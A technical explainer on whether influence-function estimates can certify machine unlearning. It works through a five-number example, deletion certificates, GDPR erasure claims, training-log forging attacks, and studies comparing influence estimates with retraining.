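# Can approximate influence estimates certify that training data no longer shapes a model?

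## How influence estimates and deletion certificates work

Machine unlearning is the task of removing the effect of chosen training examples from a model that has already learned from them. Developers may need to do this when people withdraw consent for the use of their photographs, or when an attacker is found to have slipped corrupted examples into the training set. Deleting the files is not enough, because the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, still hold information about the deleted examples. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) note in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* that an outsider who can query the model can often recover this information. The sure way to remove it is to train a new model from scratch on the remaining data. For a large neural network, that can take about as much computation as the first training run, so researchers look for a way to edit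 the finished model with much less computation, and for some assurance that the edit worked.

The influence function, a tool from statistics, is the derivative of a model's parameters or outputs with respect to the weight of a training example. An influence estimate approximates this derivative to predict what removing the example would do, and that prediction can be used to edit the model. Certified unlearning, a standard from privacy theory, requires that nobody can reliably tell the edited model from one trained without the data. Whether an influence estimate can support such a certificate depends on how large its error is and whether anyone can bound that error. A model with a single parameter is enough to show where the error comes from.

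### Training and the leave-one-out effect

To train a model is to look for the parameters θ that make its average loss small. With N training examples z₁, …, z_N, the average loss is

J(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(zᵢ, θ),

where ℓ(z, θ) is a number that grows as the model fits example z worse. The gradient ∇J is the list of slopes of this loss, one per parameter, and at a minimum every slope is zero. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves. In a steep-sided valley a push moves the lowest point only a little, and in a flat one the same push moves it a long way.

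In a small example, the training data are the five numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and the model is a single number θ that should lie close to all of them. The loss on the number x is ½(θ − x)², so the best θ is the mean, 4. The gradient for each number is θ − x, which gives 3, 2, 1, 0 and −6 at θ = 4. These gradients add up to zero because the downward pull of 1, 2 and 3 on θ balances the upward pull of 10. The Hessian is 1 everywhere.

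To delete the 10, we split the data into a forget set, the data to remove, which contains only the 10, and a retained set of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Retraining from scratch on the retained set gives the mean of that set, 2.5. The leave-one-out effect, meaning the actual change when one example is removed and the model is retrained, is therefore 2.5 − 4 = −1.5. Retraining from the finished weights, which start at 4, would also end at 2.5, because this loss has only one minimum.

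### The influence formula

Frank Hampel introduced influence functions to robust statistics in 1974. Starting in 1977, Dennis Cook developed related diagnostics to find the observations a regression depends on. The datasets were tiny by today's standards; one 1980 paper by Cook and Sanford Weisberg used 24 examples and 10 parameters. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought the method to modern machine learning.

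The derivation starts by lowering the weight of an example z by a small amount t, instead of deleting z outright. (Koh and Liang raise the weight, which flips the sign. The downward convention here is that of Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*) The new optimum θₜ minimises J(θ) − tℓ(z, θ), so the gradient of that expression is zero there:

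∇J(θₜ) − t∇ℓ(z, θₜ) = 0.

Write θₜ = θ* + Δ, where θ* is the old optimum, and replace each gradient by its straight-line approximation around θ*:

∇J(θ*) + HΔ − t∇ℓ(z, θ*) − t∇²ℓ(z, θ*)Δ ≈ 0.

The first term is zero, because training had reached the minimum. The last term multiplies two small quantities, t and Δ, so the derivation drops it. That leaves HΔ ≈ t∇ℓ(z, θ*), or

Δ ≈ t H⁻¹∇ℓ(z, θ*).

The gradient measures how strongly the example pulled on the parameters, and H⁻¹ converts that pull into the distance they move. Since z started with weight 1/N, deleting it means setting t = 1/N. For the number 10, this gives Δ ≈ (1/5) × 1 × (−6) = −1.2, so the influence estimate of the new mean is 2.8, while retraining gives 2.5.

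Influence estimates are often used to predict how deletion changes some output f of the model, such as its loss on a test example. The chain rule gives a predicted change of t∇f(θ*)ᵀH⁻¹∇ℓ(z, θ*), which adds a second straight-line approximation to the first. Suppose the test example is the number 2. At θ = 4 its loss is 2 and the slope of that loss is also 2. Since the predicted change in θ is −1.2, the predicted loss after deletion is 2 + 2 × (−1.2) = −0.4. A squared loss cannot be negative, and the true loss after retraining is 0.125.

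All of this rests on four assumptions:

- **A unique minimum.** Suppose the model predicted a + b, with two parameters in place of θ. Every pair that sums to 4 would fit equally well, and the pair that retraining ended on would depend on where it started.
- **Full convergence.** If someone had stopped training at θ = 5, retraining without the 10 would move the model by −2.5, and −1 of that would be unfinished training that has nothing to do with the deletion.
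- **An invertible Hessian.** The a + b model fails here too. Sliding along the line a + b = 4 leaves the loss unchanged, so the curvature in that direction is zero and H⁻¹ does not exist.
- **A small step.** The straight-line approximations hold only near θ*, so neither t nor the resulting Δ may be large.

Deep networks have many minima, and developers often stop training them early. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) found that influence estimates were often wrong in deeper networks.

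### What a finite step costs

The five-number problem has a unique minimum, full convergence and an invertible Hessian, but the influence estimate still understates the change by a fifth. Lowering the weight of the 10 by t moves the mean by −6t/(1 − t), while the influence estimate is −6t. At t = 0.01, the actual change is −0.0606 and the estimate is −0.06, which is close enough for most purposes. Deleting the 10 corresponds to t = 1/5, where the actual change is −1.5 and the estimate is −1.2.

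The estimate is less accurate when we delete two numbers. Without 4 and 10, the mean is 2. Influence estimates add up over a set, so the predicted change is −1.2 for the 10 plus zero for the 4, whose gradient at the mean is zero, and the estimate stays at 2.8. The 4 did not move the mean in either direction, but it limited how far the other numbers could move it, and the influence formula has no term for that.

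The derivation dropped the term t∇²ℓ(z, θ*)Δ, which would have covered the gap. Keeping it replaces the Hessian of all the examples with the Hessian of the retained ones. The result is a full Newton step on the retained data, which moves to the minimum of the quadratic approximation to the retained loss at θ*. For the pair, the retained examples have a Hessian of 3/5 and the forget set had a pull of −6/5, so the step is (−6/5)/(3/5) = −2, which lands on exactly 2. When only the 10 is removed, the Hessian is 4/5 and the step is −1.5, which is also exact. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) explains that the updated Hessian is the key difference between the two methods, and that the Newton step is exact whenever the loss is quadratic. For other convex losses some error remains, because the Hessian changes as the parameters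 move.

The Newton step requires more computation than influence estimates because each new forget set needs its own inverse Hessian, whereas influence estimates for any number of forget sets can share one. A companion paper, *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025), proposes a compromise that corrects each example's estimate for the curvature that example supplied. In simple models, this means multiplying the estimate by 1/(1 − h), where h is the example's leverage, its share of the curvature in its own direction. Each of the five numbers has h = 1/5, so the correction turns −1.2 into the right answer, −1.5. However, the rescaled estimates for 4 and 10 also add up to −1.5, while the true change from removing both is −2.

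For a mean, the influence estimate's error is small when the dataset is large. When k of N numbers are removed, the estimate captures a fraction (N − k)/N of the true shift, so for a single deletion from a million it misses one millionth of the shift. The error can be larger in models with many parameters, because one example can account for most of the curvature in some direction, however many other examples there are. In the rescaling paper, Rubinstein and Hopkins fitted logistic regression, a convex model, to fixed features from five image, text and audio datasets, one of which had 1,800 examples and 2,048 features. They removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training set at a time and refitted the model. Influence estimates typically fell short of the actual change, while the Newton step and the rescaled estimate both followed it closely. Convexity alone therefore does not make the influence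 estimate accurate, and a deletion edit based on the estimate tends to stop short of the retrained model.

### Computing the estimate for a large network

A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, and inverting it would take on the order of 10¹⁸ operations. Practical methods avoid this by using approximations, usually several together.

Damping adds a positive constant λ to the Hessian's diagonal so that it has an inverse. This works like a penalty on moving away from the current parameters, so it shrinks the estimated change. In the five-number problem, λ = 0.2 changes the prediction from 2.8 to 3.

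The Gauss-Newton matrix approximates the Hessian by treating the network's outputs as linear in its parameters. For the usual losses, it has no negative curvature, whereas the true Hessian of a partly trained network often has some.

Iterative solvers compute H⁻¹v for a given vector v without building the matrix. They use repeated products of the Hessian with a vector, each of which takes about as much computation as a gradient. Koh and Liang used two such solvers. Conjugate gradients recasts the inversion as a minimisation problem, while LiSSA, a stochastic method, sums the first terms of a series for the inverse over randomly drawn examples. According to *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025), LiSSA often needs thousands of iterations.

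Kronecker-factored curvature (K-FAC, and a refinement called EK-FAC) treats each layer separately and approximates its part of the matrix as a Kronecker product of two much smaller matrices. The first is computed from the layer's inputs and the second from the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a matrix with a trillion entries with two that have a million entries each.

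With all of these approximations, the step that takes the most computation, multiplying H⁻¹ by the gradient of the test loss, is needed only once per test example. Scoring each training example then takes a single dot product. But the choice of approximation affects the result, so two correctly computed influence estimates for the same deletion from the same network can differ because they use different values of λ or different matrices.

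### What a deletion certificate guarantees

An influence estimate is a single guess at the new parameters. A certificate is a statement about a whole procedure, and about probabilities, since training involves random choices such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. Call U the model that results when a developer trains on everything and then runs the deletion procedure. Call R the model that results from a reference procedure with access only to the retained set, most simply retraining from scratch. The deletion procedure achieves (ε, δ)-certified unlearning if, for every forget set and every set S of possible models,

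P(U ∈ S) ≤ e^ε P(R ∈ S) + δ  and  P(R ∈ S) ≤ e^ε P(U ∈ S) + δ.

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019) stated these inequalities in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* for the removal of one example, with the model retrained from scratch as R. Sarmasarkar and colleagues use the version with an arbitrary forget set and a general reference procedure. In *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (2025), R is instead the output of the deletion procedure when it receives an empty request and a model trained from scratch on the retained set.

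Closeness to the retrained model is not enough to satisfy the definition. In the five-number problem, after the 10 is deleted by influence estimate, U is always 2.8 and R is always 2.5. If S contains only the value 2.8, the left-hand inequality becomes 1 ≤ δ, which no useful certificate can meet. This failure reflects a real leak. If the deleted number had been x, the edited model would have been (60 + x)/25, so anyone who knows the retained numbers and the procedure can work out from 2.8 that the deleted number was 10.

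Guo and colleagues give the example of a linear model that assigns a weight of exactly zero to any feature absent from its training data. If a feature appeared only in the deleted example, even a tiny leftover weight on it reveals that the model was trained on that example. In the five-number problem, the Newton step removes all influence of x, because it gives 2.5 whatever x was. Guo and colleagues show that it also achieves ε = 0 for least-squares regression. For other losses, a certificate requires random noise large enough to hide the remaining error.

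The budget ε limits how well an observer can tell U from R. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) frames this as a statistical test: the observer receives a model and must decide whether it came from retraining or from the deletion procedure. If the observer accepts a false-alarm rate α, the rate of missed detections is at least

max{0, 1 − δ − e^ε α, e^−ε(1 − δ − α)},

a formula that Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, give for the parent notion of differential privacy. (Differential privacy applies the same kind of inequality to training itself, so that the model hardly depends on any one example in the first place.) With δ = 0, the limits work out as follows.

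| ε | Largest ratio of probabilities, e^ε | Best success rate when U and R are equally likely | Best detection rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 10 | 22,026 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

At ε = 0.1 the observer does barely better than chance. At ε = 1 the observer may be right almost three times in four, though confident detection stays rare. People have accepted about that much exposure before. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (Cyffers, 2025) describes a survey technique from 1965 that used two coin flips to protect sensitive yes-or-no answers. The technique corresponds to ε = log 3, or about 1.1, and each recorded answer is true with probability 75%. At ε = 10 the inequality allows the observer to be right almost every time.

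The other parameter, δ, allows for failure. A procedure that retrains from scratch but returns the original model unchanged with probability δ would satisfy the definition with ε = 0. A δ of one in a billion is tolerable but one in a hundred is not, so a value of ε means little without its δ. Gomez and colleagues describe a mechanism with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ that is more private in every respect than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

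Common practice accepts larger privacy budgets than the table would suggest. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a guide to differentially private training, treats ε up to 1 as strong protection and ε up to 10 as reasonable. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) repeats those tiers for synthetic data and calls a guarantee above 10 vacuous on its own. The argument for the middle tier is that a single (ε, δ) pair can greatly overstate the risk. For one noisy training run, Gomez and colleagues calculated that an attacker who accepts 10% false alarms could detect at most 61% of training members, whereas the limit implied by the run's ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ alone is 99.95%. That is a fair defence of that particular run, but it relies on a fuller analysis than the pair provides, so an assessor who receives only "ε = 10" learns very little.

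The tiers also don't carry over directly to deletion. They describe protection for one person or one example, while an unlearning certificate has to cover the whole forget set. Sarmasarkar and colleagues point out that extending the individual guarantee to the whole set multiplies ε. An ε of 1 for deleting a thousand examples together is therefore a much stronger guarantee than an ε of 1 for each example separately.

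## Stating what it means for data to stop shaping a model

Few people who ask a company to erase their data have in mind anything as precise as an (ε, δ) certificate, which is a statement about two procedures. An assessor has to turn their request into a claim that a test or a proof could support, and the obvious ways of doing so produce claims that mean different things.

### What the law requires

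In the European Union, the request usually rests on Article 17 of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), titled *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)*. The article lets a person require an organisation to erase their personal data "without undue delay" if one of several grounds applies. For example, the organisation may no longer need the data for the purpose it collected them for, or the person may have objected to the processing or withdrawn consent when there is no other legal ground for it. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*, lists exceptions that include freedom of expression, legal obligations, scientific research and legal claims.

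Article 17 does not mention trained models. As Gulati and Wunder (2026) note in *Deletion You Can Check*, it does not define how to test one for leftover influence. It specifies no tolerance and no model to compare against. But it defines the data by the person they concern, whichever file they are in, which matters when a document exists in two copies.

### Three claims an assessor might sign

The history claim is that the records played no part in producing the model's weights. It can be false even if the model shows no trace of the records. The behaviour claim is that the model behaves as if it had never been trained on the records, so testing it requires comparing the model with one that was not trained on them. The knowledge claim is that the model lacks the information the records contained. An evaluator can test this without a second model by trying to extract the information, but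 failing to extract it does not prove that it is gone.

Suppose Alice posts a poem on a public message board and Bob copies it into his own post. A developer trains a model on both. Alice then asks for deletion, and the developer removes her post and retrains from scratch on everything else. The history claim and the behaviour claim are both true of the new model, because Alice's post played no part in its training. But the model can still recite the poem, which it learned from Bob's copy. The same thing happens when the model is just the mean of its training data. If the data are 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 and 10, the mean is 5. Deleting one 10 lowers the mean to 4, which satisfies the behaviour claim, but this is still 1.5 higher than the 2.5 it would be with both 10s deleted.

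*Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* (Cohen, Smith and colleagues, 2022) discusses a similar case and treats Bob's copy as unavoidable. Under its standard, deletion-as-control, what an organisation stores after the deletion may depend on Alice's data only to the extent that her data had already affected other people. A stricter rule, under which nobody could tell that Alice had ever taken part, would make a public message board impossible. Allowing Bob's copy is reasonable if it contains a poem, but harder to accept if it contains Alice's home address, which is still data concerning her under the wording of Article 17.

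Copies like Bob's are common in web data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained language models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens (word pieces) of web text. They then looked for 50-token passages whose second half a model would produce exactly when given the first half. The 1.6-billion-parameter model completed 151,598 such passages. The researchers deleted every exact copy of the completed passages and retrained from scratch, but the retrained models still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages. Every leftover passage they looked up had near-duplicates in the data. Many were templates, such as the paragraph that a genealogy site prints for each surname.

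A stricter filter, which removed any text that shared five consecutive tokens with a completed passage, cut the figure to about 1%. It also removed 31% of the training tokens, and the passages the model could still complete were mostly predictable, such as counting in Roman numerals. Even a strict matching rule can miss a disguised copy. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on versions of a text in which random tokens replaced every second token, and a model with only 0.5 billion parameters learned to reproduce the original exactly.

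A better influence estimate would not help here, because it would only approximate the retrained model more closely, and the retrained model still has the passage. The claim that a model no longer has the knowledge depends on how much data the developer includes in the forget set, and it needs separate tests.

### Four models to compare against

The behaviour claim is incomplete until someone specifies which model would count as never having seen the records. One candidate is a model retrained from scratch without those records, with new initial weights and a new data order. If the developer deploys that model, it also supports the history claim, provided someone can confirm that the run took place. When used to judge an edited model, however, it is only one sample of what retraining could produce, because two runs from scratch differ even when the data are the same. Gulati and Wunder measure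 this variation by repeating the original training with fresh random choices and the forget set still included, so deletion cannot explain any difference between the two runs.

*Forget Unlearning* shows that retraining from scratch can also fail to protect a deleted record when people decide whether to withdraw after seeing a published model. Suppose a developer publishes the mean of 1, 2, 3, 4 and Alice's number, and then Alice and everyone whose number is below the mean withdraw. If Alice's number is 10, the mean is 4, so 1, 2 and 3 are withdrawn along with hers, and retraining gives 4. If her number is 0, the mean is 2, so only 1 is withdrawn along with hers, and retraining gives 3. The retrained model depends on Alice's number through other people's choices, even though her number was not in its training data.

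A second candidate is the model obtained by training the finished weights further on the retained set alone. This model most closely matches what an influence estimate predicts, because the formula describes how the current minimum moves. Comparing against it is a sensible check on the estimate but gives weak support to the history claim, because the forget set helped produce the starting weights. For example, no retained example produces a gradient along the leftover weight in Guo and colleagues' linear model, so further training would leave that weight unchanged unless the loss includes a penalty that shrinks unused weights.

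Retraining with identical random choices keeps the original run's initial weights and random seed and removes only the forget set. This isolates the effect of those records on that run, so it suits the behaviour claim about one particular model. The attribution method MAGIC predicts the retrained model. Gulati and Wunder use it as their reference for fine-tuned language models, matching the base model, optimiser, number of passes through the data and seed. Their comparison covers only the fine-tuning data and does not establish what the base model was trained on before.

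The last candidate is the whole distribution of models that retraining from scratch could produce over its random choices. Certified unlearning uses this one, and it supports the strongest version of the behaviour claim, which holds even against an observer who inspects the weights. Distributional attribution, which predicts how removing data shifts the whole spread of outcomes, has the same target. But nobody can observe this distribution directly. Xu and Strohmer (2025), in *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization*, object that an auditor would have to compare the released model with one that is both random and unknown. They propose testing only for a record's marginal contribution (what it adds beyond the retained data), which an auditor can check from the released model and the original dataset. Alice's poem would pass such a test as long as Bob's copy stayed in the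 data, because the poem would add nothing beyond that copy.

### The forging argument

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that an expert cannot settle the history claim by examining the weights. In the five-number problem, for example, deleting the 4 leaves the mean unchanged, so someone who sees only θ = 4 cannot tell whether the 4 was in the data.

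The argument concerns how networks are trained in practice, which is on minibatches, small random groups of examples. Each training step uses the average gradient of one minibatch. In the five-number problem, that gradient is θ minus the mean of the minibatch, so {1, 4} and {2, 3} produce the same step from any starting point. A developer who trained on 1 and 4 can therefore claim to have used 2 and 3, and recomputing the step will not contradict the claim.

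Thudi and colleagues imagine a dishonest developer who wants to persuade a verifier that a model has unlearned a record, without changing the model. The verifier asks for a training log that lists the weights at each step and the minibatch used to compute the next weights. To check a step, the verifier repeats it and measures how far the result is from the logged weights, allowing some difference because different hardware rounds numbers differently. The developer can forge this log with little work by taking the log of the original run, keeping its weights, and replacing each minibatch that contains the unwanted record with one that lacks it and produces nearly the same step.

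Such substitutes exist because averages over large groups resemble one another. Write g for the step that a minibatch of b examples produces. If the steps for single examples have mean μ and total variance σ², summed over all parameters, then g has mean μ and total variance σ²/b. Chebyshev's inequality gives

P(‖g − μ‖ ≥ τ) ≤ σ²/(bτ²)

for any tolerance τ. Two minibatches that both land within τ of μ are within 2τ of each other. With n independent candidates to choose from, the developer finds a match for a given minibatch with probability at least

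(1 − σ²/(bτ²)) × (1 − (σ²/(bτ²))ⁿ).

Thudi and colleagues raise this expression to the power mα to cover α possible runs of at most m steps each. The result still tends to 1 as b grows, for any tolerance τ. It depends on b only through bτ², so a tolerance ten times tighter requires minibatches a hundred times larger to keep the same value.

From this they prove that a developer who can choose the minibatch size and draw unlimited new data can extend almost any dataset into a larger one that can be forged from an entirely separate dataset. This existence theorem is about the enlarged dataset, so it does not show that a developer can forge a given run of fixed size to any tolerance.

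They also tested forging on LeNet5, a small image classifier, which they trained on the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. They picked out training steps whose minibatch contained a chosen record. To find a substitute for each, they formed many random minibatches from the other records and kept the one that landed closest to the logged weights. With minibatches of 1,000, this crude search produced forged steps that ended about 10⁻⁶ from the logged weights in all 100 trials. Larger minibatches reduced the error most, while a bigger pool of records and swapping records one at a time each helped slightly. A pool of only 1,000 records, a sixtieth of the dataset, still kept the error below 10⁻⁴.

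The set-up makes these errors look smaller than they might in two ways. Each step moved the weights by only a hundredth of the gradient, so the gradients differed by about a hundred times as much as the weights did. The forged log also keeps the original weights, so every step starts from them and the errors never build up. A developer who trained on the substitute minibatches from the beginning could end up with a different model.

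### Which definitions forging defeats

Thudi and colleagues conclude that nobody can define unlearning by the weights alone. If the definition only requires the weights to be close to some point that training could reach without the record, the original model may already satisfy it, and the developer would not have to do anything. That seems right, and it applies to influence estimates too. Showing that an edited model is near such a point proves little if the unedited model is too.

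Definitions that compare the output distributions of procedures work better. For the five numbers, one possible deletion procedure is to do nothing. If someone deletes the 4, it and retraining from scratch both always give 4, so the certificate's inequalities hold with ε = 0. This is acceptable because the 4 had not moved the mean. If someone deletes the 10, doing nothing gives 4 but retraining gives 2.5, and no useful certificate is possible. Doing nothing therefore fails as certified unlearning, which has to cover every forget set.

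Thudi and colleagues extend their argument to distributions. If a developer can forge every possible run, the developer can also adjust how often each substitute minibatch is sampled until training without the record produces the same distribution of weights as training with it. But this changes the sampling rule, and a certificate fixes the reference procedure in advance, usually as training on ordinary random minibatches. A sampling rule worked out from runs that used the deleted record is a different procedure.

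Cohen and colleagues include this restriction in their definition. After Alice's deletion, there must be a way to explain what the organisation has stored as if she had never taken part, and the random choices in that explanation must have nearly the same distribution as honest ones. In a one-digit version of one of their examples, a system starts from a secret random digit, adds each digit that users submit, and keeps only the last digit of the total. When Alice asks for deletion, the system does nothing. This is still a perfect deletion, because whatever she submitted, another equally likely starting digit explains the total without her. A forged log doesn't meet the definition, because a minibatch that a developer found by searching many candidates for the best imitation of one step is not a typical random draw.

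Forging therefore invalidates comparisons between two points in weight space, but not comparisons between procedures. It does make comparisons between procedures harder to verify, because a released model is a single sample that many procedures could have produced. Thudi and colleagues accept that certified methods give rigorous guarantees, but add that someone must still check that the developer ran the certified algorithm. Tests of behaviour have the same limitation. Gulati and Wunder note that a model's resemblance to a retrained one cannot by itself establish which data it was trained on.

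### Whether forging survives exact reproduction

Forged steps produce weights that are close to the logged ones but not identical. With the same seeds, software and hardware, floating-point arithmetic can give the same result every time, so a strict verifier could require an exact match. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) supports this approach by giving conditions under which no other set of examples could have produced the same weights. These conditions are quick to check at any logged step, and they held at every step the researchers sampled.

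In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) reply that a verifier often lacks the original hardware and that the proof covers only existing attacks, which pick substitutes from the original dataset. They measured how much honest recomputation varies, using four networks with up to 5.7 million parameters. With deterministic settings on the same graphics processor, the error was zero. With the usual settings, which can change the order of additions, it was at most about 10⁻⁶ in 32-bit arithmetic. For a LeNet on MNIST, the error was around 10⁻⁸, so the 10⁻⁶ that Thudi and colleagues reported for a similar network is roughly a hundred times too large to attribute to noise.

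Suliman and colleagues then ran the known forging attacks and compared the errors with this noise.

| Records replaced | Number format | Forged error compared with honest noise |
|---|---|---|
| Whole minibatch | 32-bit or float16 | At least 10,000 times larger |
| Whole minibatch | bfloat16 | About 100 times larger |
| One record in 2,000 | 32-bit | From 10 to nearly 100,000 times larger |
| One record in 100 | bfloat16 | From the same size to 10 times larger |

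The last row is a real weakness, since developers often train in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with coarse rounding. But a forger has to replace the record every time it appears, usually once per pass through the data, and the errors vary a good deal over a run. They are largest when the model's loss on the record is high, as it tends to be early in training, because the record then changes the weights a lot, and in a way that no other record does. For example, the minibatch {4, 10} has a mean of 7, which no minibatch drawn from 1, 2, 3 and 4 can match. The records that shape a model most are therefore the hardest to replace in a forgery.

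Choosing the tolerance is also difficult. Suppose a verifier sees errors of 10⁻⁸ on one processor and sets the limit there. The verifier would then reject an honest log from another processor, where Suliman and colleagues saw differences of up to 10⁻⁶, but a looser limit would make logs easier to forge.

A forger could also invent records. Suliman and colleagues proved that in a fully connected classifier no two distinct labelled examples have the same gradient, so exact forging is impossible with minibatches of one example. For larger minibatches, they proved that infinitely many exact matches exist if db > d₁(d + b), where d is the number of input features, b is the minibatch size and d₁ is the width of the first hidden layer. This condition can hold only if the layer has fewer units than the minibatch has examples. The matches they constructed may not be legitimate images, because their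 pixel values can fall outside the permitted range. They conjecture that finding legitimate matches is computationally infeasible.

Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, reach a similar conclusion by bounding the volume of possible records that a forger could use. For data with d features and a sufficiently small tolerance τ, the bound scales as τ^((d−r)/2), where r depends on the model and equals 2 for linear regression. For linear regression with 100 features, tightening the tolerance tenfold shrinks the bound by a factor of 10⁴⁹. They infer that a forger would need very unusual records, which statistical tests on the logged minibatches could detect. Such tests would help against invented records, but the attack of Thudi and colleagues uses genuine training records, so a verifier would have to detect it by the size of its errors.

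All of these defences need the training log, so someone with only the final weights can't use them. With a complete log and matching hardware, a verifier can make a strong case for the history claim, but only by repeating the training run. To avoid this, researchers are working on auditable procedures. For example, *zkUnlearner* (2025) presents a framework for cryptographic proofs of unlearning that includes defences against the known forging attacks.

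## Checking influence estimates against retraining

Influence estimates are meant to avoid retraining the model for every deletion. An assessor can still retrain for a few deletions and check whether the estimate predicted the results. If it did, that is some reason to rely on it for deletions that nobody has retrained for. Researchers have argued for years about how to carry out this check and what its results mean.

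### The procedure and its scores

Koh and Liang set the pattern for these checks. They picked a handwritten digit that their model had misclassified and estimated how removing each training example would change the loss on it. They then retrained without each of the 500 examples with the largest estimates, one at a time, and plotted the predicted changes against the actual ones. The two matched closely for logistic regression. Koh and Liang repeated the test on a small convolutional network (CNN), an image classifier with a nonconvex loss, using the top 100 examples and retraining from the already trained weights for 30,000 steps.

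Three scores can summarise such a plot. Pearson correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line. Spearman correlation does the same after replacing each value with its rank, so it depends only on the order of the values. Absolute error is the size of the difference between prediction and outcome, in the units of the loss or parameter. In the five-number problem, the influence estimates and leave-one-out effects for the mean are as follows.

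| Number removed | Predicted change in θ | Actual change in θ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.60 | +0.75 |
| 2 | +0.40 | +0.50 |
| 3 | +0.20 | +0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | −1.20 | −1.50 |

Both correlations are exactly 1, even though every nonzero prediction is a fifth too small. The shortfall shows up only in the absolute error, which averages 0.12.

The two correlations can also differ. Suppose an estimate gets the 10 exactly right but reverses the order of the other four changes, so that the 1 is estimated as 4. The Pearson correlation is still 0.8, because the 10 dominates it, while the Spearman correlation is 0.

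A ranking is enough to find the most important records, but anyone who edits a model to delete a record also needs the size of the change, because a certificate has to cover the remaining distance between the edited model and the retrained one. A single multiplier can't always correct the sizes. It works for the five numbers because they all have the same leverage, but in most models leverage differs between examples. Rubinstein and Hopkins added a mislabelled test image to the training data of a classifier for trucks and cars, then compared the predicted and actual effects of removing it. The influence estimates tended to understate how much the model's output for that image would change.

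### The fragility finding

The CNN in Koh and Liang's check had only about 2,600 parameters. Basu and colleagues asked whether the agreement would hold in larger networks. They began with the Iris dataset, which describes 150 flowers by four measurements, and a network small enough to invert its exact Hessian. This ruled out errors from an approximate solver. They took the test flower with the highest loss and the top sixth of the training examples, and retrained from the finished weights for 7,500 steps.

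The Spearman correlation between influence estimates and retraining results was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.508 without it. Some of that drop may come from the damping of 0.001 that was added because the Hessian could not be inverted without the penalty. In a separate test, widening the hidden layer from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Adding layers also lowered it, and the curvature of the loss rose with depth.

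For each test image, the image-classifier experiments compared influence estimates with retraining results for the 40 most influential training images. The table gives the Pearson correlation between the two, then the Spearman correlation, for the small CNN and for ResNet-50, a 50-layer network. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs.

| Network and dataset | Highest-loss test image, with weight decay | Median-loss test image, with weight decay | Highest-loss test image, no weight decay |
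|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN, MNIST | 0.95 / 0.87 | 0.92 / 0.82 | 0.41 / 0.35 |
| ResNet-50, MNIST | 0.24 / 0.22 | 0.29 / 0.19 | 0.08 / 0.13 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 0.46 / 0.36 | 0.24 / 0.09 | 0.32 / 0.14 |

With 40 points, a correlation below about 0.31 could easily arise by chance, so none of the ResNet-50 results on MNIST is clearly different from zero. The pattern is less consistent in networks of intermediate size. The 13-layer VGG13 reached a Spearman correlation of 0.73 on CIFAR-10 without weight decay and 0.63 with it. Weight decay seems to help in many cases, but an assessor can't assume that it will.

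The largest test used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs. Basu and colleagues chose two test images at random, removed each of the 50 most influential training images in turn, and retrained from the finished weights for two epochs (passes through the data). Both correlations were below 0.15 for each test image.

Koh and Liang had checked only the examples with the largest estimates. Basu and colleagues repeated the small CNN check with 100 training images from the 30th percentile of the influence scores, and the correlations with retraining fell well below those for the top 100, even with weight decay. This smaller experiment matters more for deletion than their larger ones because a request to delete an ordinary record will usually concern an example like these. Checking only the largest estimates also cannot catch an example whose influence is wrongly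 estimated as negligible, which is the most dangerous mistake in a claim of no influence.

The correlation can be lower in the middle of the range even if the errors there are no larger. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 everywhere. The correlation is then 0.995 for the top examples if their predicted effects have a standard deviation of 1, but 0.45 for the middling examples if theirs have a standard deviation of only 0.05. An assessor would need the absolute errors for the middling examples, not just the correlation, to support a claim that they have no influence.

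### Noise in the reference

Retraining seldom gives the same answer twice, so the change it measures has its own error. On ImageNet, Basu and colleagues trained their original network for two more epochs on all the data. The loss fell by 0.679 on one test image and rose by 0.066 on the other. A leave-one-out run of the same length includes this drift as well as the effect of the missing image, and removing one image out of 1.2 million is unlikely to change the loss by anywhere near 0.679.

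A control run that continues on all the data for the same number of steps can remove the drift that all runs share. For the five-number model stopped early at θ = 5, subtracting the control run's −1 from the total of −2.5 leaves the correct leave-one-out effect, −1.5. This shared drift would not affect the correlations anyway, since it shifts all the points equally. But drift also varies from run to run, and a single control cannot remove that variation.

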